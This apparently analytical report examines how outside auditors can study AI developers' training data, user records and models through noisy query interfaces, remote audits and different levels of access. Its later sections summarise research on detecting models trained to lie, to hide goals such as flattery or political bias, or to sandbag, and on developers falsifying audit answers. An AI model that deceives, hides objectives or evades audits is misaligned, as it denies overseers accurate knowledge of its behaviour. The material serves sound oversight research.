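Checking a single link would often have failed to reveal the missing shares. If Americans had shared a link 1,000 times in a month, the filter would have removed roughly 230 of them. The noise in that total had a standard deviation of about 150, so even someone who knew the exact number could have attributed the difference to chance. For a link with 10,000 shares, the gap would have been about fifteen times the standard deviation, which is too large to attribute to chance.

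Facebook's privacy rules may have done more than the noise to keep researchers from finding the error. Researchers asked for summary statistics, and Meta replied that it could not meet all such requests and still guarantee privacy. Yet Facebook could have released a few national totals with very little loss of privacy, since noise large enough to hide any one user is tiny compared with a whole country's total. Those totals would have exposed the error only if Facebook had calculated them separately from the filtered data. Giglietto's comparison worked because he had a second set of figures from Facebook.

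The same FAQ discourages researchers from checking the data against other datasets, because differences in coverage make such comparisons unreliable. Its current wording dates from after Facebook became Meta in October 2021, so it may not show what researchers were told before the error became known.

Allen and colleagues had come across a symptom of the error two months before Facebook admitted it. The threshold could explain a fake news share of 7% of clicks, but the share in the Facebook data was 10%. The remaining gap could have come from other differences, such as the Nielsen panel covering only desktop computers, and with so many known distortions in the data, one more discrepancy did not stand out. The gap closed when Facebook restored the missing users. Buntain told Alba that researchers "shouldn't have trusted Facebook so much" and should have demanded more evidence that the data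 were valid.

### After the error

Facebook supplied corrected data, and the project continued. By April 2023 the dataset had grown to 63.5 million links, according to Robinson.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) used the corrected data to follow four years of news reading. The researchers found that the gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened around early 2018 and again in early 2020, near the dates of two changes to Facebook's ranking algorithm. They could not tell whether the algorithm was the cause, partly because the second change coincided with the pandemic. Because of the noise, they drew their news sites from the most-viewed 1% of websites, which accounted for over 77% of all views. This was enough to study national trends but left out small sites.

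Meta still documents the dataset for researchers. In 2020, King and Persily asked regulators to require companies to share privacy-protected data. European law has since given some researchers a right to request data from large platforms.

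## Could auditors question training data and user records through a noisy interface?

Auditors could use a noisy interface to estimate how common something is in a developer's training data or user records. The interface would help little in finding out whether the data contain a particular test question, person or book, and it would reveal some of the developer's trade secrets almost exactly. Google already uses differential privacy to study its own users' conversations. Companies that have let outsiders ask questions have generally kept the right to refuse to answer.

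### A counting query, step by step

Suppose that a developer puts its training documents on a server that an auditor can query but not browse. The auditor asks how many of the documents give medical advice. The server could handle the request in five steps:

1. It applies the auditor's rule, such as a set of search terms or an instruction to a language model, to each document separately.
2. It counts at most k matching documents from any one source, such as a website.
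3. It adds random noise to the total.
4. It deducts the query's ε from a budget, and turns down further queries once the budget has run out.
5. It logs the question, the ε and the noisy answer. If anyone asks the same question again, it returns the old answer, which costs nothing extra.

Adding or removing one source changes the count by at most k. To hide a change of that size, the server can add Laplace noise with a scale of k/ε. The chance of an error larger than t is then e^(−tε/k), so about 95% of errors are no larger than 3k/ε.

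| Most documents counted per source (k) | ε | Noise scale | 95% of errors within | The same, as a share of 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 0.025% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 300 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5% |

If the true count is 120,000, the auditor gets a nearly exact answer as long as each source supplies one document. If the true count is 12, the answer is useless at every setting in the table, because even the least noise could easily change it to −15 or 40.

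A hundred queries at an ε of 0.1 use up an ε of 10, which allows a set of answers to be about 22,000 times as likely with a source's documents as without them. The Census Bureau's method of adding up losses would give a total of about 7, with a δ of one in ten billion. If the auditor asked the same questions at an ε of 0.01, the total would be only 1, and the count of 120,000 would still usually be within 300 of the truth. If each source supplies one document and the groups don't overlap, counting the documents in each of fifty languages uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count, because each document appears in only one group. Auditors can share answers, so they would all have to draw on one budget.

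### Whose influence should the server limit?

When one source supplies many documents, the server must either add more noise or leave some documents out of the count. Suppose one health website supplies 50,000 of the 120,000 documents, and no other source supplies more than 1,000. With a limit of 1,000 documents per source, the server counts only 71,000 before it adds any noise. A limit of 50,000 would let it count everything, but 95% of its answers would then fall within about 1.5 million of the true count. With a limit of one, the noise is tiny, but the auditor learns how many sources give medical advice rather than how many documents do.

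The auditor knows the size of the noise but not how many documents the limit left out, and Facebook's data showed how much damage omissions can do. Asking how many sources hit the limit would not help here, because the true answer is 1, which the noise would hide.

The guarantee also covers only the unit the designers choose. If forty newspapers wrote about the same person, removing that person from the training data would change forty sources, so an ε of 0.1 per source could mean an ε of 4 for the person. To give the person a stronger guarantee, the server would have to know who appears in which document. User records are easier to protect this way because each conversation belongs to an account.

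### Is this document in the data?

Auditors often want to know whether a particular test question, private detail or book is in the data, and differential privacy is designed to hide that.

Suppose the auditor asks whether one document is in the data, so the true count is 0 or 1. At an ε of 0.1, any answer is at most 1.1 times as likely in one case as in the other. An auditor who starts with even odds and uses the answer as well as possible would be right about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. At an ε of 5, the figure could rise to 99%, but then anyone else with access could find out just as easily whether any other document is in the data.

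Sometimes the auditor can ask about a group instead. If 80,000 of the 100,000 books in a pirated collection are in the training data, and each book counts as one source, an error of 30 in the count doesn't matter. The auditor could establish that the developer used the collection, although no author could find out whether their own book was included.

Noisy counts work less well for test questions. The auditor could ask how many documents contain at least one question from a test, and an answer of 4,000 would show that the test had spread widely through the data. But a single file can contain the whole test, and the noise would hide that file. Counting test questions instead of documents doesn't solve the problem. Removing that one file could change the count by thousands, so the server would have to add thousands of times as much noise.

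*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for analysing conversations, leaves out questions about single records because these are "inherently less compatible with privacy". An audit interface could make an exception for people who ask about their own material. If the answer depends only on one author's book, an exact reply does not reduce other contributors' privacy. The developer would have to check that the person asking is the author. It might still refuse because the answer could help the author sue, but it could no longer say that it was protecting the author's privacy.

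### The developer's data mixture

A developer's data mixture is the share of its training data that comes from code, books, web pages and so on, and it is a trade secret. Noise doesn't protect it, because differential privacy hides what any one contributor adds to a total, and the mixture is calculated from totals. Suppose 3 billion of a developer's 10 billion documents are code. An error of 30 documents would change the 30% share by less than a millionth of a percentage point. Blurring the share by five percentage points would require errors of about 500 million documents, which would make the count of 120,000 meaningless.

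A statistics agency has no such problem, because its job is to publish accurate totals. A developer that wants to keep its mixture secret could give auditors ranges, such as "between a quarter and a half", or show them the figures under a confidentiality agreement. It could also refuse, but it would have to cite trade secrecy rather than the privacy of the people in the data.

### Clio and Urania

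AI companies have built several systems for summarising user records. One is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to study how people use its Claude models. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar answers and drops groups with too few conversations or users. Other models describe each remaining group and check the descriptions for private information. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Urania* that nobody can say exactly how much protection this gives, because it depends on how well the models follow their instructions.

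Liu, Cohen and their co-authors, all at Google, designed Urania as a differentially private alternative. It groups conversations with a noisy clustering method and adds noise to the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only a group's most frequent keywords, so it can't repeat a private detail from a conversation even if it doesn't follow its instructions.

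The noise removes a lot of information. The researchers tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified version of Clio. The total ε below is the sum of the parts of the privacy budget.

| Total ε | Share of the Clio-style system's topics that Urania found |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at an ε of 17 to 300 at an ε of 5. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-style system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues could not tell which types of topics disappeared. But small groups are generally the hardest to preserve, and the conversations about self-harm that an auditor is looking for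 may form a small group.

Chen and his co-authors, most of them also at Google, designed SHIP, which instead starts with the analyst's questions and works out which facts it needs from each conversation, such as the topic and the type of help the user wanted. It then publishes an artificial table that roughly preserves how often those facts occur together. The researchers had a language model answer factual questions using only each system's output. The model answered 6% correctly with Urania's output and 63% with SHIP's, at an ε of 1 on WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

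The comparison favours SHIP, because it was designed to answer set questions, while Urania was designed for open-ended exploration. The reference answers also used the same kind of three-level categories as SHIP. Still, the result suggests that choosing the right questions in advance can matter more than a larger privacy budget. At an ε of 10, Urania scored only 7%, and SHIP scored slightly lower than it had at an ε of 1. Chen and colleagues found that SHIP did badly at tracking topic changes in long conversations. An auditor studying how ordinary chats drift towards dangerous subjects would face the same problem.

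Very large collections allow much stronger protection, because the noise in a count doesn't grow with the number of conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. All its results together had an ε of at most 0.04. It still sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and reported, for example, that nearly 80% of the conversations that followed social media trends involved pictures of people. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of how users worded their requests.

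Both Urania and this study guarantee privacy for each conversation, not for each person. For someone with 50 conversations in the sample, ε could be up to 2, which is still fairly strong protection. The study shows that the method can work at this scale, but Google's own staff chose the questions, so it doesn't show that outsiders could use the method independently.

### Can auditors trust the server?

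A developer that runs the server could change the answers or read records it had promised not to read. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that lets outsiders check part of this.

A user's device encrypts a record and attaches a list of the programs that may process it, along with their privacy settings. The programs run in sealed sections of computer chips, and the chips can prove what software is running there. A separate service, sealed in the same way, releases the decryption key only to programs on the list. It also tracks how often the programs have used each record, so the operator can't reset the privacy budget without destroying the keys. Google publishes the code and records the approved programs in a public log.

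Cheu and colleagues report that the system is in use, but caution that someone might still learn something from the timing of programs or the length of encrypted files. The system also doesn't stop anyone from submitting fake records. An auditor could use a similar system to check that the server had added the right amount of noise. For training data, the auditor would need separate evidence that the documents on the server were the ones the developer had trained its model on.

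### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outsiders use it to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, in more than half of the conversations it studied.

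Anthropic ran the queries itself and gave the researchers a description of each group of conversations and the number in it, but not the conversations themselves. Its contracts allowed it to review results on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), staff edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended groups in each study. They withheld descriptions of how users got around safeguards and told the researchers why.

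This is a lot of freedom by industry standards, but Anthropic chose the three partners, partly because it already knew them, and had the final say on what to share. The pilot left out business customers and was slow. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August, when two of the three groups were still writing up theirs. Anthropic says the work took too many resources to expand easily.

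The pilot didn't use differential privacy, and readers can sometimes recover a withheld group by subtraction, as with withheld census counts. In the appendix's example, 70 of 100 conversations show "low" frustration and 29 "medium", so the missing one was "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it exposes an identifiable person or organisation. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows, using a local copy of Clio, that the system can leak private facts despite its protections, and argues that the Imperial audit did not rule out such leaks.

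Errors by the model that classifies the conversations may be a bigger problem for auditors than noise. Suppose that 250 of 250,000 conversations encourage self-harm, and the model correctly flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The count would be about 2,750, eleven times the true number, and noise of 30 either way would add little to that error.

Anthropic warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault in every one, and may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". The researchers couldn't read the conversations to catch such mistakes. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but people use Claude differently, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Staff removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions for this reason.

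### Research data centers and validation servers

Statistics agencies can let outsiders use real records without publishing them. In the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, sworn researchers work on confidential records at secure computers. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains that they can't bring in their own electronics and receive their results only after staff have reviewed the project. The researchers can ask detailed questions about small groups, but they need project approval and have to wait for the review. Jarosz and colleagues report that data users worry about the cost and about bottlenecks for smaller institutions as more people turn to the centers after the ban on noise.

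With a validation server, researchers don't have to travel. The agency gives them synthetic data with the same columns as the real records. They use the synthetic data to write and test a program, which the agency then runs on the real records, and it sends them the results after checking them. Good synthetic data also give researchers an early idea of the answer, but the program will run even if the synthetic data are poor, and the final result comes from the real records either way.

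That last step is essential for an audit. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that synthetic data can miss subtle patterns of social inequality and so mislead auditors who rely on it alone. It recommends combining public statistics with remote analysis and secure access to real, detailed records.

### Remote audits

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has built an AI counterpart to the validation server. The company being audited puts its real data on a server and gives the auditor a mock version. The auditor uses the mock data to write a program, then submits it with an explanation. If the company approves the program, the server runs it on the real data and the auditor downloads the answer. OpenMined's 2023 design starts with user records, but it could also cover training data.

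*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial at the video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers asked whether its recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and found that it didn't recommend them disproportionately. The researchers never saw the data, so the company could skip a long legal review.

LinkedIn combined the same software with noise. According to OpenDP, a project that develops open-source privacy software, outside researchers could query about 70 million rows, each showing the top post in a user's feed during one session. Every query had to be differentially private, and LinkedIn's data managers set the researchers' budgets. This is close to the interface at the start of this section, although it covered a social network's feed rather than chatbot conversations. The trials were small,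 with four outside researchers across the two companies, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website.

Another OpenMined trial, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, was designed to let the institute test the company's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. A sealed chip held the questions and the model and ran only code that both had approved. The run took less than two hours, but it used public stand-ins for both the model (GPT-2) and the questions. With more work, an auditor might use the same method to check whether a secret test appears in a developer's training data without showing the developer the test. The developer would still have to agree to an exact answer, since noise would hide whether the test was there.

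Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. This is too strong for intellectual property, because an approved answer about the data mixture reveals the secret no matter how safely the server computes it. They are more convincing when they note that companies could refuse any question in these trials, and that a law may be needed to make them answer important ones.

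| Arrangement | What outsiders work with | Main causes of delay | Who can block a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy query interface | Noisy counts | Few, once the server is running | Whoever sets the budget and the permitted queries |
| Research data center | Real records in a controlled place | Background check, project approval, review of results | The statistics agency |
| Validation server | Synthetic records, then checked results | Staff run and check each program | The statistics agency |
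| OpenMined's remote audit | Mock data, then approved answers | The company reviews each program | The company |
| Anthropic's pilot | Descriptions and sizes of groups | Study design, legal and privacy reviews | Anthropic |

A noisy interface gives auditors the most independence in choosing each question, because the server can answer automatically without anyone at the company approving the question. But it can't show them a conversation, so they can't check whether a count measures what it appears to measure. A developer could allow such checks by pairing the interface with something like a research data center. In the self-harm example, an auditor who read a random 200 of the 2,750 flagged conversations would find about 18 real cases. Scaling that up to all 2,750 gives an estimate of about 250, which is the true number. However, this requires someone outside the company to read 200 private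 conversations, most of which the model flagged by mistake.

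## What can an auditor find with restricted access to the model?

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can measure averages well, such as the gap between a model's decisions about two groups. Falsified answers and hidden goals are harder to find this way. Access to the model's internals helps with only some of these problems. Adding noise, which protected census respondents, does little to protect a model's weights and makes audits less precise.

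### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading commercial models had relied mainly on prompts and replies. Their main objection was that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. An auditor can therefore prove that a failure exists by finding one harmful reply, but can't rule out failures even after seeing a million harmless ones.

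They also argued that black-box auditors can't test a model separately from the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match how it reached an answer.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful reply, instead of trying changes one by one. Researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on open models, then reused them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

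Casper and colleagues also give an example of how a model's internals could show that a fault is absent. If nobody can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't pandering to the user's politics. The argument is sound, but the test would rarely rule out pandering in a capable model, because its activations may well encode what users say about their politics even if it doesn't pander to them.

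The paper supported its argument by listing techniques that each kind of access allows. It didn't measure how much more auditors find with deeper access.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues used these distinctions to define three access levels for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use | Main risks |
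|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, replies and written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models | Misuse of a version without safeguards |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Details of how the company ran its own tests | Large jumps in capability | Leaks about the model's design and ways around its safeguards |
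| AL3 | Activations, gradients and unrestricted fine-tuning | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | Cases where the release depends on the result | Reconstruction of some of the weights |

Even AL1 gives auditors much more access than a customer gets. It gives them at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them longer. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2 safely. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026.

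Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At the lowest of their four levels, an auditor spends a few weeks querying one system and takes most of the company's statements on trust. They estimate that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which isn't feasible yet.

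Both schemes are based on the assumption that more access makes an audit better. Charnock and colleagues add that one kind of access can't generally replace another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to detect from the model's replies even if the auditor has all the training data.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and outputs a verdict. They varied how much of the model the probe had access to, how many queries it had, and how many parameters it contained. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

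| Task | Models tested | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and probe size |
| Detect a falsified answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

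The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, and it can be at most 1. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

We would expect this from simple sampling. Suppose predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3. With two queries per group, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.3, but with fifty per group it falls to 0.06. The auditor mainly needs more predictions, since they already contain the necessary information.

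### Detecting a falsified answer

In the second task, the developer returns the model's answer to a different query from the one the auditor sent. For example, an auditor who asks how a hiring model rates one applicant might receive its rating of another. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar input to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

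They scored the probes with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two falsified answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The falsified answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

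When the probe saw only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had, because either answer is plausible from an unfamiliar model. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, raised it further, by 0.06 for the last layer, almost nothing for the middle one, and 0.05 for the first. With all of this access, the average AUROC was roughly 0.69, which is better than guessing but too low to justify accusing a developer of fraud over a single answer.

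The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and still carries details that later layers discard. In this experiment, the developer passed on the model's real activations, but for the wrong input. A more determined developer might invent activations to match the query, though faking several consistent layers is harder than faking one answer.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts from open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and reply but not the instruction.

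| AUROC for lies of a familiar kind | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with thirty times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. These are average scores, and results differed widely between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's, so a rule about how much access auditors need could be too strict for one model and too lax for another.

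The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. In these tests, models denied knowing an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer under similar pressure, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and all the transcripts, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. On lies where the model chose a different answer, probes trained on the Llama and Mistral models did no better than guessing. Probes with access to hidden layers tended to get slightly worse at spotting unfamiliar lies when trained on more transcripts. They may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive rather than to recognise lying in general.

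This is a serious problem for auditors, who rarely know in advance how a model might lie. False alarms can also outnumber real cases, as with the self-harm conversations. Among 10,000 replies that include 100 lies, a detector with an AUROC of about 0.97 might flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies.

The experiments give only a rough guide to audits of commercial models. The classifiers in the first two tasks had just five inputs and three small hidden layers. Training the probes also required examples already known to be honest or false, which a real auditor might have to get from the developer. Other methods could do better than the probes with the same resources. Still, the results qualify Charnock and colleagues' claim that different kinds of access can't replace one another. More queries can replace access to internals when the auditor wants an average, and can partly replace it for familiar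 lies, but they did not help detect falsified yes-or-no answers.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Auditing games test whether people can find a problem without being told what it is, unlike lie detection tests, where the auditor knows what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to an API did not.

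The game is often useful to advocates of deeper access, but it can't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, because the successful team they describe had both. With only four teams, skill or luck could also have made a difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues designed a larger, repeatable test. They gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to admit the habit. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the habit.

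| Tools | Runs in which the agent found the habit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies that began with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internals meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

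The three best tools were all black-box. One of them made the model write users' messages. When the agent used it on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, the model wrote messages from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behavior in 14 of 16 runs.

Access to the model's internals did help in some cases. With a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But with each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15. The change meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

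This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that auditors need access to a model's internals to find hidden behaviour. The habits came from narrow extra training, and a better investigator might learn more from the same white-box evidence. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another auditing game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

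The black-box tools also need more control than a chat window provides, because the auditor has to remove the usual chat format or write the start of the model's reply. A developer could allow this without revealing the model's internals.

Black-box auditors also depend on what models write down. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the more often models with a planted bias openly used it in their written reasoning, the more often black-box audits succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. These auditors would lose their best evidence if a model reasoned without writing its steps down.

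### Adding noise to a model's outputs

A developer could let auditors see log-probabilities but add noise to them, so that the numbers are less useful for copying the model. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 50%, and the interface adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the log-probability. The auditor will see a figure between about 45% and 55% two times out of three. If the interface draws new noise each time, the auditor, or anyone trying to copy the model, can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers. This reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/√100, or 0.01, and narrows the range to 49.5%–50.5%.

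Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, tested a system that adds noise to the scores behind a model's answers. They designed it to use on customers suspected of copying a model, not on auditors. In one test, they trained a copy of an image classifier on the classifier's noisy scores. The copy reached 50.0% accuracy with one query per image and 60.4% with sixteen, almost the same as the 60.5% it reached without noise.

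The interface can prevent such averaging in two ways. It can add the same noise each time someone repeats a question, which kept the copy's accuracy at 50.3% even with sixteen queries per image. It can also limit the number of queries. Someone with 1,000 queries who asks each question ten times can cover only 100 different questions. *CREDIT* (2026) finds that under a fixed limit, a copier loses more from asking fewer distinct questions than they gain from averaging.

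Both measures also weaken audits. Suppose an auditor sends two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the true difference in log-probability is 0.05. If the interface adds the same noise each time a query is repeated, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14 however often the auditor repeats the queries, so the auditor can't tell whether the model treated this applicant unfairly. With 10,000 different pairs, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 0.0014, so the auditor can still detect a general bias. A query limit would rule out such a large sample. In Goyal and colleagues' lie detection test, having 100 transcripts instead of 3,000 lowered the AUROC by 0.17 when the test didn't use hidden layers and by 0.06 when it did.

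Repeated noise isn't a complete defence against copying either. A copier can reword a question slightly to get new noise, or train on many different questions so that the errors partly cancel. In Wang and colleagues' image test, training across many images undid about 40% of the accuracy loss that the noise caused in the original model.

Stronger noise changes the model's answers. Wang and colleagues had to reduce a language model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 53% before two of the three copies gained nothing from its scores. An auditor who tested the less accurate version would learn little about the model the public uses.

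### Why weights have no privacy budget

The Census Bureau could set a privacy budget because it knew it had to hide the contribution of any one person. There is no accepted definition of what must be hidden about a model's weights.

Differential privacy compares the answers from two neighbouring databases. For a model, neighbours could be two sets of weights that differ in a single number. Hiding one number among billions would be easy, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying what the model can do.

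At the other extreme, any two models could count as neighbours. With a total ε of 0.1, any set of answers would then be at most 1.1 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. This would protect the model well, but the auditor would learn almost nothing. A census bureau can publish accurate totals without revealing much about any one resident, but an auditor wants to learn about the model itself, which is also what the developer wants to protect.

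Theory doesn't yet provide another measure to use as a budget. Wang and colleagues prove how many repeated queries it takes to remove the noise from the scores for one input, but they write that a minimum number of queries needed to copy a whole model "remains open". A developer can therefore cap an auditor's queries, but can't say how much of the model's value a given cap protects.

### Restricting access without noise

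An interface can return exact results, rather than blurred ones, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. With Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any analysis they like but can't copy the weights. Whether the weights stay secret depends on what the interface returns. Suppose a simple layer multiplies two inputs by two hidden weights and adds the results. If the inputs (1, 0) give 3 and the inputs (1, 1) give 5, the weights must be 3 and 2. Working out the weights for a layer with 8,000 inputs takes about 8,000 input-output pairs. A long document could supply them, because the layer processes each token separately and so produces one pair per token.

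Auditors may not need such detailed output. In the lie detection test, Goyal and colleagues averaged each hidden layer's activations over the whole reply and reduced the result to 256 numbers. An interface could return only that summary, or run the auditor's probe itself and return one score per reply. Both would reveal much less than the full activations, though the study didn't test how much someone could reconstruct from either one.

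Auditors who work on site can follow up on what they find without waiting for someone to add a new function to the interface. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which separate "clean teams" examine confidential material under strict rules.

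### Auditors have secrets too

These arrangements mostly protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a reliable audit also has to protect the auditor. They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The auditor may need the weights or training data, while the developer wants to check that the auditor is following the agreed rules, which may mean watching the tests.

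Test questions that a developer sees could end up in the training data of its next model, and high scores would then mean little. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. Even a developer that sees only the method can prepare for it. Software in Volkswagen's cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test, and then changed how the cars ran. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect an audit, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

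When an auditor uses the developer's API, the developer can record every question. Some companies offer not to keep these records, but auditors can't easily verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test therefore tried OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

The trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used secure enclaves, which are sealed sections of chips that can hide each side's material from the other. Bucknall and colleagues note that the method allowed only predetermined tests and revealed the model's architecture to the auditor. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved had to be online at the same time. A trusted intermediary could run more varied tests, but both sides would have to accept it, and the developer would lose some control.

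There are also good reasons to let developers see the tests. After an early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can help by giving auditors more access and information, without seeing the questions. Keeping the questions private preserves the auditor's independence, but it makes copying harder to detect because the developer can't check the queries for suspicious patterns. Private tests would probably need a strict query limit or a sealed environment.

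### Is it the real model?

All these tests assume that the answers come from the model the developer says it is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could, deliberately or by accident, run a smaller model than the one it advertises. In an audit, the developer might supply a safer version than the one it sells.

An auditor can check for a substituted model by comparing patterns in the answers. Suppose a model, asked many times for a random number from 1 to 10, returns 7 in 60% of its replies, while a possible substitute does so in 50%. With 400 replies, the percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the ten-point gap would stand out. Auditors can also look for wrong answers that a particular model gives repeatedly, or compare a reply with others sampled from the genuine weights.

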